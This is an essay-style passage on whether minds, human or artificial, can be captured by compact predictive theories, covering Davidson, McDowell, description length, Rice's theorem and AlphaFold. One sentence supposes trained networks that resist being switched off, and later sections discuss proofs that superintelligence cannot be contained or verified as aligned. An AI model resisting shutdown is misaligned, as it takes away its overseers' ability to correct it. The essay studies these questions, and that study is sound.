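A standard of reasoning is codifiable if someone can state it completely as a finite set of principles. Several philosophers deny that rationality is codifiable, and some have concluded that there can be no exact science of the mind. If that followed, the difficulty of codifying how minds should reason would also limit how well we can predict what they do. This would support claim B (that no compact theory predicts a mind in detail) without relying on the complexity of minds. The debate goes back to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in *Mental Events* (1970) that beliefs and desires do not fit into strict laws.

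### Davidson's thesis

Davidson held that no strict law, meaning a law with no exceptions and no escape clause such as "other things being equal", connects mental states with one another or with physical states. He also held that every mental event is a physical event, and that the laws of physics apply to it under its physical description. He denied only that anyone could write a strict law using words such as "believes" and "wants".

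One of Davidson's examples shows how a law connecting reasons with actions can fail. A climber wants to be rid of the man sharing his rope, and believes that shaking the rope would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake, and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief give him a reason to shake the rope and also cause him to shake it, but he does not do it on purpose. The law would have to require that the reasons cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

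Davidson's general argument starts from how people work out what others think. Suppose a woman walks out of a play at the interval, and her friend concludes that she dislikes it. He is also assuming that she knows there is a second half, doesn't feel ill and hasn't just gone to get drinks. Each of these assumptions rests on others, and Davidson thought there was no end to them. A psychologist who tried to define disliking a play in terms of bodily movements would have to keep adding conditions about what the woman notices or cares about, and those conditions are mental too.

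Davidson accepted that this interdependence does not rule out laws, because physicists also measure one quantity with the help of theories about others. He thought minds were special because of the standard interpreters use to choose among the combinations that fit. The friend could explain the woman's exit by supposing that she loves the play and believes the best view of the stage is from the car park. He rejects this explanation because it makes her absurd. According to Davidson's principle of charity, interpreters must look for a theory on which a person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as far as they can judge.

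Interpreters need charity in this sense to be justified in ascribing any belief at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* explains, if people could be mostly irrational, countless combinations of beliefs, desires and meanings would fit their words and movements, and interpreters could not choose among them. Interpreters can recognise a mistake only against a background of thoughts that make sense. Richard Grandy proposed a milder version of the principle, in which interpreters avoid attributing inexplicable errors instead of maximising agreement. This allows for what the person could not have known or worked out.

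Interpretation also stays open to new evidence. If the woman mentions the next day that her babysitter had rung, her friend will change his mind about why she left, and perhaps about what she meant by "I've had enough". Physicists revise their theories too, but they never prefer a theory because it makes the objects they study more rational. Davidson concluded that a law tying a belief to a physical state would subject the belief to two standards that can conflict. He called the resulting looseness "nomological slack" ("nomological" means "to do with laws") and thought it essential as long as we regard people as rational animals.

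Davidson also believed, following W. V. Quine, that several interpretations could fit all possible evidence about a person, with no further fact to make one of them correct. He did not base his thesis on this, because rival interpretations might differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit, and then a law could refer to what they have in common.

### McDowell on correcting the standard

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows about how to act. In 1985 he applied a similar thought to Davidson's thesis, arguing that our grasp of rationality can itself be mistaken and that sometimes we understand another person only by correcting that grasp.

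Suppose there was no babysitter. The woman paid £40 for her ticket, found the play dull and left. Her friend is baffled because he thinks people should get their money's worth. She points out that the £40 is gone whether she stays or leaves, so her only choice was between a dull hour and a pleasant one. He comes to agree and no longer sees her leaving as a waste. He has given up a principle about how to treat money already spent, rather than a factual belief, since he knew all along that the theatre would not refund the ticket.

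McDowell argues that nobody can say in advance which corrections of this kind are still to come. People's current conception of rationality always falls short of the ideal they are trying to grasp, so no permanent list of principles captures the ideal. In *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality*, McDowell (1998) connects this with two ways of making events intelligible. One is to show that they follow a regularity, as natural scientists do. The other is to see them as part of the life of someone trying to live up to an ideal. He thinks the second is no less a way of finding out how things are, and for that reason he distances himself from Davidson's appeal to Quine.

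The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler account of most cases in which someone struggles to understand another person and then succeeds. The interpreter learns something new, or gives more weight to a fact he already knew, but keeps the same standard of what is reasonable. The babysitter is one such case. Davidson appealed only to new evidence, never to changing standards. This is a good point about Davidson and probably about most everyday puzzles, but people sometimes change their minds about what is reasonable, as the friend did about the ticket.

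A correction can be written down once someone has made it. Economics teachers tell their students to ignore costs they cannot recover, and the friend could add this to his list. McDowell's argument therefore gives a reason to think nobody will ever know that the list is complete, but it does not prove that no complete list exists.

### Child on context and complexity

William Child (1993) thought that the generalisations people actually use support Davidson's thesis, though he did not claim to prove it. "People leave plays they find dull" is true for the most part, but it fails if the playgoer is the author's sister, has to review the play, is sitting in the middle of a row or would have to go out into pouring rain. On this view, covering every case would take a degree of detail unsuitable for a law. Child also pointed out that there is no fixed set of ends that everybody pursues, or even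 that one person pursues throughout her life, so a law of choice could not list people's ends once and for all.

Matches raise the same difficulty. A match lights when someone strikes it, provided that it is dry, there is enough oxygen, the wind is not too strong, and a very long list of other conditions holds. A strict law about matches would be enormous too, but nobody infers that physics cannot describe them. If the woman's ends vary, a law can include the ends she has that evening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Child's argument does not explain why the law could not, even in principle, include the context.

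The same article suggests a better reason to expect exceptions, which is that the demands of rationality compete. People ought to believe what all their evidence supports, to change as few beliefs as they can when surprised, and to act on everything relevant. Someone with fifteen minutes to decide whether to see the second half of a play cannot do all of this properly. If no objective ranking determines which demand should give way, no principle strictly settles what she ought to do, and each principle holds only "other things being equal". Alison McIntyre argued in 1990 that it can even be more rational to act against one's considered judgement than to follow it, because the judgement may be wrong. Whether a ranking exists is unsettled, and Davidson's own remarks support both answers.

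### From what people ought to do to what they will do

Suppose that McDowell is right and no finite list of principles says what the woman ought to do. The conclusion that no strict law predicts what she *will* do seems to come from an argument like this:

1. Nobody counts as having a mind unless rational principles largely govern what she thinks.
2. Those principles are uncodifiable, so for any principle of the form "someone who believes A and B ought to believe C", there may be a case in which she believes A and B but ought not to believe C.
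3. A law of the form "someone who believes A and B, and whose brain is in state P, will believe C" can therefore fail in the same way.

The third step does not follow. The principle is about what she ought to believe, while the law is about what she will believe, and people often fail to believe what they ought to. A friend who has watched her leave four dull plays at the interval can predict that she will leave the fifth. He can predict this even if he thinks leaving wastes the £40, and persuading him otherwise would not improve his forecast. But someone with a perfect theory of rationality would make bad predictions about the many people who sit through the second half because they have paid for it.

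McDowell's defenders could reply that norms and behaviour are connected, since Davidson's principle of charity implies that people mostly think as they ought to. That connection does make norms useful for prediction, but it is too weak for the argument, which needs every gap in the norms to produce a gap in the laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no straightforward way to infer the absence of strict laws from the uncodifiability of rationality, and calls uncodifiability in McDowell's sense a red herring.

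Jaegwon Kim (1985) reconstructed Davidson's argument without it. If someone believes that it is raining and that if it is raining the match is off, then on Kim's reading she must also believe that the match is off, because we would not otherwise count her as having the first two beliefs. This principle holds in every possible world, whereas the laws of physics could have been different. If strict laws matched each of these beliefs with a brain state, one could replace the beliefs in the principle with brain states and derive a physical law that could not have been different. One could also reason in the other direction and make the necessary principle depend on a physical fact that could have been different. Kim took both results to be unacceptable and concluded that there can be no such laws.

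Kim's version needs strict principles of rationality, which McDowell says we cannot have. Davidson did not believe in strict psychological laws either, so he could blame the unacceptable result on the principle rather than the matching laws. People do sometimes miss obvious consequences of what they believe. The argument may survive if the principle says only that, other things being equal, such a person will believe that the match is off. Even then, it is doubtful whether the replacement is legitimate. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and the number of planets is eight, but it does not follow that there had to be more than seven planets.

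### How much rationality a mind requires

We can also test Davidson's thesis by asking how rational someone must be before others can ascribe beliefs to her. In *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, Jackman imagines a "cerebroscope" that describes anyone's brain in as much detail as its users want. They find that whenever it detects a certain state, the person believes that rhubarb is nourishing. Davidson would say that this correlation could never be a law, just as it is not a law that small wooden towers are rooks, even if every such tower in the house is one. A piece is a rook because of how players move it, and they could use a tower as a knight. If the cerebroscope one day detects the rhubarb state in someone who could not reasonably have the belief, Davidson thinks that interpreters must not ascribe it to her, despite her brain state.

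Jackman objects that this depends on which ideal of rationality they are applying. A robust ideal would require people to be consistent, draw every consequence of their beliefs and believe only what their evidence supports. Nobody meets this standard, and doing so probably takes more computing power than a human brain has. A conflict with this ideal is therefore no reason to reject the cerebroscope's reading, since real people have plenty of beliefs they should not have.

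A minimal ideal would include only the inferences that anything with a mind always makes. Interpreters might well have to overrule a device that reported a violation of this ideal, but a physical theory could have the ideal built into it. Brian Loar, who thought that mental states are defined by their causal roles, proposed fifteen constraints of roughly this kind. One is that someone who believes neither of two claims is true does not believe either of them. A scientist could look for physical states whose causes and effects mirror these constraints, and a cerebroscope designed to detect those states would never report a belief that violated them. Davidson needs an ideal that interpreters always enforce and that no physical theory can capture, but according to Jackman, no ideal has both features.

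A defender of Davidson could take a position between these options and argue that charity applies to a person's thoughts as a whole, so that she can break any single norm but not most of them at once. This is more demanding than Loar's constraints and still fits real people. But a theory of the brain could also describe a tendency to get most things right, provided that someone could say what counts as right. The defender would then have to show that nobody can say this even approximately, and McDowell's argument gives no reason to believe that.

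Engel (2002), in *La rationalité est-elle incodifiable ?*, similarly argues that a substantial core of the rationality people actually have must be codifiable. He sees Davidson's use of charity as relying on the thesis that rationality is uncodifiable, and objects that the principles must come from somewhere. Loar's constraints are a plausible start on such a core. One can accept this core and still agree with McDowell about the rest, including what to do about money already spent and when an explanation is good enough.

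### What is left for people who model agents

A particular reasoner could be entirely predictable even if a theory of ideal reasoning is impossible to complete. Language models may already be an example. A model's weights and code determine how likely it is to give each reply, although nobody has a complete account of what it ought to reply.

The thesis also leaves room for theories that do use words such as "believes" and "wants", because Davidson rejected only strict laws and explicitly allowed hedged ones. He later suggested that the concepts of every science except basic physics pick out only the causes that interest us, and that strict laws do not contain such concepts. If so, a model of agents, like a theory of earthquakes or infectious disease, will have exceptions, and people can rely on it where exceptions are rare.

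Exceptions do matter to someone who wants a guarantee. AI safety researchers would like to prove that a machine with harmless goals will never do certain things. If Davidson is right, any such proof that describes the machine in terms of goals and beliefs will include the qualification "other things being equal". A proof that the machine's code has some property could be strict, but somebody would still have to show that a machine with that property is harmless.

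The gap between norms and predictions also affects an objection to agent foundations. Some researchers want a theory that could take a physical description of any system, from a bacterium to a neural network, and identify the agents in it and their goals. Philosophers in the tradition of Wittgenstein and McDowell have a reason to think this aim is misguided. To call something an agent is partly to evaluate it, since agents can get things right or wrong. For example, some bacteria swim towards a chemical that resembles food but that they cannot digest. A physical description can include where they swim, but calling this a mistake also assumes that they were supposed to find food. According to the objection, every physical or mathematical definition of agency either includes an evaluative idea of this kind, perhaps called "function" or "fitness", or fails to distinguish mistakes from other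 behaviour.

One can reply by asking which practical problem the missing definition would solve. Researchers who want to predict a bacterium or build a safe machine need to know how it works, and they usually find out by experiment. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular thing, such as delete a file. Security researchers still learn a great deal about individual programs by running them and recording what they do. Someone who makes the objection can accept all of this. She can even agree that a complete causal account of agents is possible and that engineers could build a reliable detector of agents, because her claim is only that neither would explain what makes something an agent.

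On that reading, the two sides hardly disagree about prediction. The objection counts against anyone who hopes to derive the ordinary meaning of "agent" or "mistake" from physics. But a researcher who wants to know which trained networks will resist being switched off can look for any property that predicts this resistance, without deciding whether the networks that have it deserve to be called agents. The property must be simple enough to find and use, and Davidson's and McDowell's arguments don't settle whether it will be.

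## Can a mind be too complex for a compact theory?

Looking for a simple property that predicts what an agent will do assumes that such a property exists. Claim B is that no compact theory predicts a mind in detail, and the most direct argument for it is that too many of a mind's details matter. Mathematicians have an exact measure of how much a description can be shortened, and they can prove that most long descriptions can hardly be shortened at all, but it is much harder to show that this is true of descriptions of minds.

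### Objects that are their own simplest description

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts studied networks of simplified neurons. Each neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs is. They proved that such a network can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. John von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, thought this meant that no one could name a function of the nervous system that no mechanism could perform. But he was not sure that anyone could describe these functions completely and unambiguously.

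Von Neumann's example is recognising triangles. A triangle with straight sides is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines and triangles that consist only of shading. Each addition makes the description longer, and it is unclear where to stop. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of the general ability to see that two shapes are alike. Von Neumann could not say whether a description of that ability would fill thousands of volumes, millions, or some wholly impractical number. He suggested that the simplest definition of visual likeness might be a list of the connections in the part of the brain that detects it.

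Von Neumann offered this only as a possibility, and he still expected a theory of the brain. A machine that performs 10¹² operations in one calculation will probably make a mistake unless each operation fails less than once in 10¹² times. A theory of such machines therefore has to include the number of steps and the chance of failure, which ordinary logic ignores, and he thought it would come to resemble thermodynamics. Physicists use thermodynamics to predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where any of its molecules are, so a similar theory could leave out nearly all the detail.

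David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, turned von Neumann's suggestion into a distinction between two types of theory. A Type 1 theory states what a system computes and why, separately from how it computes it. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies, has a Type 1 theory, and its definition is the same whether a digital computer or an arrangement of lenses computes it. Marr saw no reason to expect a Type 1 theory for every problem that animals solve. Sometimes many processes act at once, and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr called an account of such a case a Type 2 theory, and his leading candidate was protein folding.

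Marr also gave an example from his own field, Béla Julesz's proposal that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics of brightness. The theory is clean, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same. Marr preferred a messier account with many separate grouping processes, some with seemingly arbitrary biases toward vertical or horizontal arrangements. He granted that a theory like Julesz's may very often predict correctly even if the true explanation is quite different. A system with only a Type 2 theory can therefore still have a compact theory that is right most of the time. He also warned that researchers can never be sure they are dealing with such a system, since failing to find a clean theory does not show that none exists. He thought of the two types as ends of a spectrum.

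Evolution gives a reason to expect messy mechanisms. The biologist François Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes things out of whatever is lying around, as opposed to an engineer who orders the right parts. Some freshwater fish in stagnant pools began to swallow air and absorb oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger wall absorbed more, so pouches formed, and these became lungs. Jacob argued that history matters more as objects become more complex, and that one can explain a system's properties from its parts but not deduce them in advance. He described the human brain as a jet engine on an old horse cart, because evolution had added a reasoning cortex to older structures that control emotion. (Neuroscientists have since rejected the neat division of the brain that he relied on, but not the point about tinkering.)

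Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with lenses. The light-sensitive cells point towards the light in an octopus and away from it in a vertebrate. Optics does not determine this direction, and one bit (a single yes or no) is enough to record it. Arbitrary features like this make a mind complex only when there are a great many of them. If the design of a brain reflects a million independent accidents, each with two equally likely outcomes, a full description needs about a million bits and no general principle will shorten it. But someone who knew only optics could still have predicted a good deal about both eyes.

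### Counting short descriptions

The description length of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference never exceeds a fixed amount, because one can always add a translator to the program. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, but most strings can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

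A simple count proves this. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. Shortening one of them by more than 10 bits requires a description of at most 9 bits. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 such descriptions, and each describes at most one string, so fewer than 1 string in 1,024 can be shortened this much. The same bound holds for longer strings, since at most 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 of the 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

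A wiring diagram for a brain picked at random from all the possible ones would therefore almost certainly have no short description. But brains and neural networks are not picked at random. Something can also look random and still have a short description. The first million binary digits of π pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, yet a few lines of code can print them. Inspecting a long string cannot settle whether it has a short description either. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for any consistent formal system, there is some length such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's shortest description is longer than that. This result parallels Marr's warning that researchers may have missed a clean theory.

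The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes two bits, which makes about 775 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a synapse takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of connections would fill around 450 terabytes, more than half a million times the size of the genome. Since the genome cannot contain this list, it can only contribute to a process that grows a brain, and the rest of the wiring must depend on regular patterns, experience and chance.

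DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a cleaner case because its experience included no outside data. It started from the rules of chess and learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its network has over 20 million weights, but the learning code, the rules of chess and the starting value of the random number generator determine all of them (apart from small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers and orders its calculations). Together these form a complete description of the weights that is far shorter than the weights themselves. But nobody can use this description to say which move AlphaZero will play in a given position without first repeating the training.

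A short recipe for making a mind is therefore not a compact theory of that mind. A useful theory must also let us make predictions with much less work than repeating the whole process. The physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's "logical depth" as roughly the time its shortest program takes to produce it. A trained network can have a short description and great depth. It is unclear whether large language models have even a short description. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, but its recipe includes more than 15 trillion word fragments of training text, which take up tens of terabytes.

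The counting argument also concerns exact reproduction, which most theories don't attempt. Thermodynamics, for example, doesn't use the positions of individual molecules. Such examples don't refute Claim B, which is about predicting a mind *in detail*, but they show that an object with very complex details can still be simple in some respect that people care about.

### The argument that complex systems have no adequate model

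An AI entrepreneur and a philosopher have drawn a much larger conclusion from complexity. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, hold that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers can only execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
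2. A machine with human-level intelligence would need an adequate model of whatever produces human intelligence.
3. What produces it is a complex system, namely a human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
4. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can build such a machine.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) calls a model adequate if its predictions are accurate enough to rely on in the context where people need them. The paper also uses "complex" in a technical sense, for systems that evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, change their behaviour with context and have no fixed set of possible states.

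A newer essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026), bases the fourth step on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over all possible histories. The essay shows how this can fail with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Someone who starts with £100 has £225, £90, £90 or £36 after two rounds, and the average of these is £110.25, a gain of about 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins as often as she loses is down 10 per cent every two rounds. Almost everyone who keeps playing is eventually ruined, although the average over all players grows forever.

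In machine learning, engineers train a model to make few errors on a sample of past cases. A low error rate on that sample is a reliable guide to later performance only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people keep creating situations unlike earlier ones.

Non-ergodicity alone cannot support the fourth step, because Peters's gamble is non-ergodic and anyone can model it exactly in one line. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, but if so, some other property of those systems must prevent modelling. Also, having no guarantee of success does not make failure certain. A doctor has no guarantee that her next patient will resemble any in her textbooks, but she still does much better than chance.

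Landgrebe and Smith's replies to two well-known objections are stronger. The first objection is based on a standard theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. They answer correctly that the theorem does not establish whether training on a finite sample will find the right weights. The second is based on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, and therefore a brain. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that they claim only that nobody can obtain the equations and the starting conditions, not that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable once known.

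This reply makes the word "impossible" hard to defend. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a critique of the first edition, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes the claim that no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. He finds that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but argue for the first. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem, but instead of giving a comparable proof, they cite the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not happen. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they rely on says complex systems are algorithmic. His criticism applies to the second edition too, since the core argument has not changed.

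Rapaport also objects to the second step. An engineer who wants a machine that converses as well as people do needs it to produce similar results, but does not need to copy the human system that produces them. The results do not have to be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be a success. Engineers also build steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith count among the systems that cannot be fully analyzed mathematically.

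Landgrebe and Smith respond to the achievements of language models by questioning the tests. Leading models scored near 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests are not evidence of missing ability, but they predict that machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training material. Taken literally, this prediction is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 fragments, so most long sentences that people type into a language model are new to it, and it still answers them. If Landgrebe and Smith mean situations that are new in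 some deeper way, they need to specify how new so that researchers can test the prediction.

The argument has less bearing on claim B than it seems to. Its authors divide the world into complex systems and logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, and they put computers in the second group. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can emulate a human mind only partially, as a forecast emulates the weather. By this classification a language model is not itself a complex system, and they call such models perfectly computable. Their argument would then limit theories of human minds, and of the human world that AI systems act in, but not theories of the AI systems. (A partial emulation can be worth having in any case, as people who check the forecast before a picnic know.)

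### Systems that nobody can shortcut

Even a perfectly computable system may be hard to predict. The physicist Stephen Wolfram studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. In the one he called Rule 30, each cell is 1 or 0. To find a cell's next value, look at the cell and its right-hand neighbour. If both are 0, the new value is the same as the left-hand neighbour's value, and otherwise it is the opposite. A row with a single 1 develops like this, with dots for zeros:

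```
. . . . 1 . . . .
. . . 1 1 1 . . .
. . 1 1 . . 1 . .
. 1 1 . 1 1 1 1 .
1 1 . . 1 . . . 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any pattern that Wolfram could find. He conjectured that no method can find a distant entry much faster than working through the rows before it, a property he called computational irreducibility. The conjecture was still unproved in 2019, when he offered prizes for answers to questions about this column. If it is true, people can have a complete and very short description of a system and still have no better way to predict its behavior than to run it.

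A small change to the rule allows a shortcut. In Rule 90, a cell's next value is 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they are the same. From a single 1, this produces the pattern of odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, and one can work out a cell in the billionth row from the roughly 30 binary digits of its position. So some simple rules are reducible and others aren't, and one usually can't tell which by looking at them. Some questions are easy even for Rule 30. Its pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, so the leftmost 1 in row one million is one million cells from the centre.

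Irreducibility is thus a property of particular questions about a system. There may be no quicker way to find out the exact words a model will produce than to run it, but there is clearly a quicker way to predict whether it will reply in French to a question in French. For the hard questions, running the system is often a good option, because engineers can copy a network and test the copy on any input they like, which nobody can do with a person. But they can't supply next year's inputs, because those depend on what other people and machines will do.

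### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers have argued from Turing's work on the halting problem that predicting AI systems is impossible in an even stronger sense. Suppose a program H could determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's code, uses H to find out whether that program stops when it reads its own code, and does the opposite. When D reads its own code, it stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

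Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953, extends this result to nearly every question about what programs do. Take the question whether a program prints "yes" when it receives the number 1. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that a checker C answers this question correctly for every program.
2. Choose any program P and any input *x*, and write a new program Q. Whatever number Q receives, it first runs P on *x* and discards the result, and then prints "yes".
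3. If P stops on *x*, Q prints "yes". If P runs forever, Q never gets as far as printing anything.
4. C's answer about Q therefore reveals whether P stops on *x*.
5. Since P and *x* could be anything, C would solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist.

The same trick works for any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. (If a program that runs forever without output has the property, one applies the argument to the property's absence instead.)

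The programs need not be complicated. In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, Edmonds and Bryson describe a group of agents that each hold a store of tokens. Each agent gains one token at every step, can give tokens to others, and then chooses its next plan by checking whether some agent's store is empty. Such groups can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them. Edmonds and Bryson also prove that if formal specifications can express basic arithmetic, no general method can turn every satisfiable specification into a program that meets it, or check whether a given program meets a given specification.

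Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They prove that no procedure can correctly determine, in finite time, whether running a program would harm humans for every program and input. Their proof constructs a program that runs a given program P on an input *x* and then does something harmful. The constructed program causes that harm only if P stops, so a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem. Gabriel Adriano de Melo and colleagues use Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a given standard of alignment.

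These proofs are valid, but they only rule out a procedure that works for *every* program. For any single program, either a trivial procedure that prints "harmful" or one that prints "harmless" gives the right answer. The theorem does not show which one, but it does not prevent anyone from finding out. Edmonds and Bryson give the example of which of the first *n* programs stop on which of the first *n* inputs. For each *n*, a finite table contains all the answers, even though no single method produces the correct table for every *n*. Some individual programs do behave in ways that a given set of axioms cannot settle, such as one that searches for a contradiction in those axioms. But nobody has shown that questions about the safety of an actual AI system are unanswerable in this way.

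Engineers also choose which programs to write. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because they had written the kernel with the proof in mind. Melo and colleagues likewise recommend building AI systems from components already proved to be aligned, and requiring the systems to stop within a finite time.

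A checker can also be useful without answering every question. It can approve the programs it can prove safe and reject all others, including many harmless ones. Such a checker would reject the program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof as soon as it found the harmful instructions at the end, without having to determine whether P stops. Rice's theorem allows checkers like this, but it remains uncertain whether one would ever approve a powerful AI system.

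Undecidability also disappears, at least in principle, when inputs and running times have limits. A language model that reads at most 1,000 word fragments and always writes a reply of limited length can have only finitely many one-turn conversations, and a computer could check them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of the maximum length, so nobody will ever do it. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which the halting problem doesn't measure. Rice's theorem also applies to payroll software as much as to minds, so it can't be evidence that minds are especially hard to predict.

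In practice, writing the specification may be harder than checking it. Edmonds and Bryson point out that a fraud detection system changes the kinds of fraud people attempt, so its designers cannot fully state its task in advance. Proving that an AI system is harmless would first require a precise definition of harm, in a world that the system will alter. For such cases, Edmonds and Bryson recommend supplementing design with experiments that test hypotheses about how a system behaves.

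### What happened to protein folding

Marr's example of a problem without a clean theory was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. At any moment, only a few of the possible interactions along the chain matter, but those few are decisive, and which ones matter keeps changing. So a theory that ignored some interactions would go wrong at some stage of the folding. Marr thought the most promising work of his day was a brute-force approach by Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel, who modelled the chain in some detail and let the simulated forces act until it settled.

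Simulating protein folding turned out to be extremely slow. A detailed simulation advances by about two millionths of a nanosecond per step, so a protein that takes a millisecond to fold needs some 500 billion steps. Researchers managed this for some small proteins. The breakthrough came in 2020, when DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 reached close to experimental accuracy for most of the proteins in a blind competition. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out. It also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold can predict a typical structure in minutes without simulating the folding.

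Marr seems to have been right that protein folding has no clean theory, or at least nobody has found one. AlphaFold can still predict the folded structure accurately, without following all the interactions step by step. It is not the kind of compact theory Marr had in mind either. The basic laws of physics that govern the atoms fit on a page, whereas AlphaFold has about 93 million weights, but it is useful because it is so much faster. Researchers disagree about how much physics it has learned. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found evidence that it had learned an approximate measure of how stable a structure is. The same year, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues found that the folding pathways implied by several structure predictors, including AlphaFold, matched experiments poorly.

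A learned predictor of this kind might one day forecast what AI systems will do, even if claim B is true and no compact theory of them exists. But it might miss the rare change that makes a system dangerous, just as AlphaFold often predicts a normal shape for a protein with a mutation that stops it from folding properly. AlphaFold also had 170,000 solved protein structures to learn from. Nobody has a comparable collection of examples for agents far more capable than today's, and some of the failures people most want to predict would be too harmful to allow even once.

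## Is intelligence more like momentum or like evolutionary fitness?

Claim C holds that ideal models misdescribe real advanced agents, even as approximations. This does not follow from minds being too complex for any theory to predict in detail, since such a mind could still come close to an ideal agent in the respects that matter. In September 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo started a long argument over Claim C with an essay about a way of thinking he called "realism about rationality". According to the wiki article *Something like realism about rationality*, the participants do not agree on what the dispute is about.

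### Ngo's comparison

A car's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. If a 1,000-kilogram car moving at 20 metres per second hits a parked car of the same mass and the two lock together, they initially move at 10 metres per second. Calculating that speed doesn't require knowing how the bumpers crumple.

An organism's fitness is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to leave, and no simple equation gives this number in terms of more basic traits. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against malaria, so it raises fitness where malaria is common and does little good elsewhere. Ngo thought that calculating an organism's fitness would basically require a description of its whole body, its genes and its environment, so he did not think biologists had merely failed to find a simple equation so far.

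Realists about rationality, in Ngo's sense, think that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum. He expected them to be more like fitness. The main beliefs he grouped under the label were these:

- A simple and powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general.
- There is an ideal decision theory, and very advanced AI will very likely be an agent.
- Given some evidence, there is an objectively correct degree of confidence to have in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
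- Some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct, as in mathematics, and an idealised process of reflection would lead people to values that don't depend much on arbitrary starting points.
- Contradictory preferences are very bad, even when they have no clear bad consequences.

Ngo did not claim that all of these beliefs are false. He was optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world, but he expected intelligent thought to be harder to formalise than most subjects, whereas realists expect it to be easier. He also excluded brute-force definitions such as AIXI from the first belief, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple description of biology.

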